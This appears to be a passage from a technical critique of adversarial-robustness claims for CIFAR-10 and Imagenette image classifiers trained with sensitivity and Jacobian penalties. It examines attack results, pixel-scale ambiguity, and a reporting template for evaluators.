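| HopSkipJump | 71 / 69 | 93 / 78 | 56 / 49 | 97 / 89 |

Carlini-Wagner passes its control here, since it cuts the undefended network's accuracy to 2%. On the combined model, it lowers accuracy more than the transferred examples do, and accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows. An evaluator should hope to see these patterns. At a budget of 1, the combined model keeps 73% accuracy, compared with 26% and 11% for the models that use only one of the penalties. This is the best evidence in the paper that using both helps.

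The same table contradicts the claim that the sensitivity penalty stops gradient attacks even at very large budgets. With the penalty alone, accuracy was at most 11% against untargeted Carlini-Wagner at the smaller budget. The combined model's accuracy fell to 10% at the larger budget. HopSkipJump again failed on the undefended network, so there is still no useful measurement of the combined model's robustness to label-only attacks.

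### What a budget of 3 means

Fidel and colleagues don't give the pixel scale, so a reader has to work out how large these changes are. Three scales are plausible for CIFAR-10.

| Pixel scale | Budget of 3, as typical change per colour value | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 14 levels out of 255 | 46 levels |
| 0 to 255 | 0.05 levels | 0.2 levels |
| Standardised (divided by a spread of about 0.25) | 3 levels | 12 levels |

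The 0 to 255 scale can't be right, because Carlini-Wagner would then have broken nearly every image on the undefended network within a distance of 0.012 on a 0 to 1 scale, whereas the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump needed a median distance of about 0.13 on other undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The 0 to 1 scale is the usual choice for such tests, but the published figures don't rule out standardised inputs.

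On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, a budget of 3 is six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and a budget of 10 is twenty times. Ding's max-margin network keeps 66.09% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5. Under the direct attacks, the combined model appears to keep nearly the same accuracy at 10, which is implausible enough to make an evaluator suspect the attacks before looking at any other column.

The limit on joint accuracy holds whichever of these scales was used, because all the attacks used the same one, but it applies only to budgets of 3 and 10. Fidel and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, including 0.5, and the combined model may be reasonably robust at those. An evaluator who wanted to compare this model with other defences would start at 0.5.

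### A later test by some of the same researchers

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the combined loss. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, where they used the sensitivity penalty to make networks' decisions easier to explain by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered. They also ran AutoAttack on each network, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

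| Training | VGG19, clean | VGG19, AutoAttack | PreResNet10, clean | PreResNet10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 2 | 96.8 | 0 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 93.1 | 13 | 90.0 | 49 |
| Jacobian penalty | 92.9 | 15 | 90.2 | 47 |
| Adversarial training | 94.1 | 42 | 79.2 | 58 |

Moshe and colleagues don't state the budget or norm for AutoAttack, so these figures can't be compared with results elsewhere. In the table, adversarial training is clearly better on VGG19, with higher clean and robust accuracy. On PreResNet10, its robust accuracy is nine points higher than the sensitivity penalty's, but its clean accuracy is eleven points lower.

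The two penalties give almost the same result on both networks. If the sensitivity penalty only hid adversarial examples and the Jacobian penalty only pushed them away, their results under AutoAttack should have differed, since it includes a search that needs no gradient. The sensitivity penalty seems to have moved the boundary a little too, which makes sense because both penalties favour networks whose outputs change slowly. This overlap weakens the case for combining them, which rests on each providing what the other lacks.

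### A reporting template

The template below covers both families of attack. The last column gives its entries for the combined CIFAR-10 model, with accuracies at budgets of 3 and 10.

| Entry | What to report | The combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Norm, budgets, pixel scale, attacker's access | $L_2$, 3 and 10, full access; no pixel scale |
| Images | Number, clean accuracy, same images for every attack | 1,024 untargeted and 113 targeted; 89.02% on the full test set |
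| Control | Every attack on the undefended model | Carlini-Wagner 4 / 4, PGD 29 / 20, HopSkipJump 52 / 44 |
| Loss-surface attacks | Losses, steps, step size, restarts | Carlini-Wagner 64 / 63, PGD 73 / 67 |
| Boundary attacks | One with gradients and one with labels only; starting points, queries, distance curve | HopSkipJump 77 / 68; none that follows the boundary with gradients |
| Transfer attacks | Which models the examples came from | PGD from the undefended model, 53 / 22 |
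| Adaptive attack | Which part of the defence it targets | Restarts and averaging, both built on Carlini-Wagner |
| Very large budget | Accuracy where every image can become plain grey | Not reported; needs a budget of about 28 on a 0 to 1 scale |
| Joint robust accuracy | Counted image by image, with sampling error | At most 53 / 22, each with an error of about 1.5 points |
| Certified accuracy | A proven lower limit, if there is one | None |

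Evaluators should publish the adversarial examples along with the table, or at least a file listing the smallest distance each attack found for each image. Anyone who invents a new attack can then add a column and recompute the joint figure without repeating the old tests. Evaluators comparing two defences should run the same attacks on both, because an extra attack can lower the joint figure but never raise it.

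The template has no pass mark, because the robust accuracy a system needs depends on its use. Mahmood and colleagues consider a close election in which one candidate leads by two points and 12% of voters leave that contest blank. They assume that a dishonest printer alters every ballot, that the classifier resists the attack 90% of the time, and that voters let three in ten of the ballots spoiled by the attack stand. The trailing candidate then wins by about half a point.
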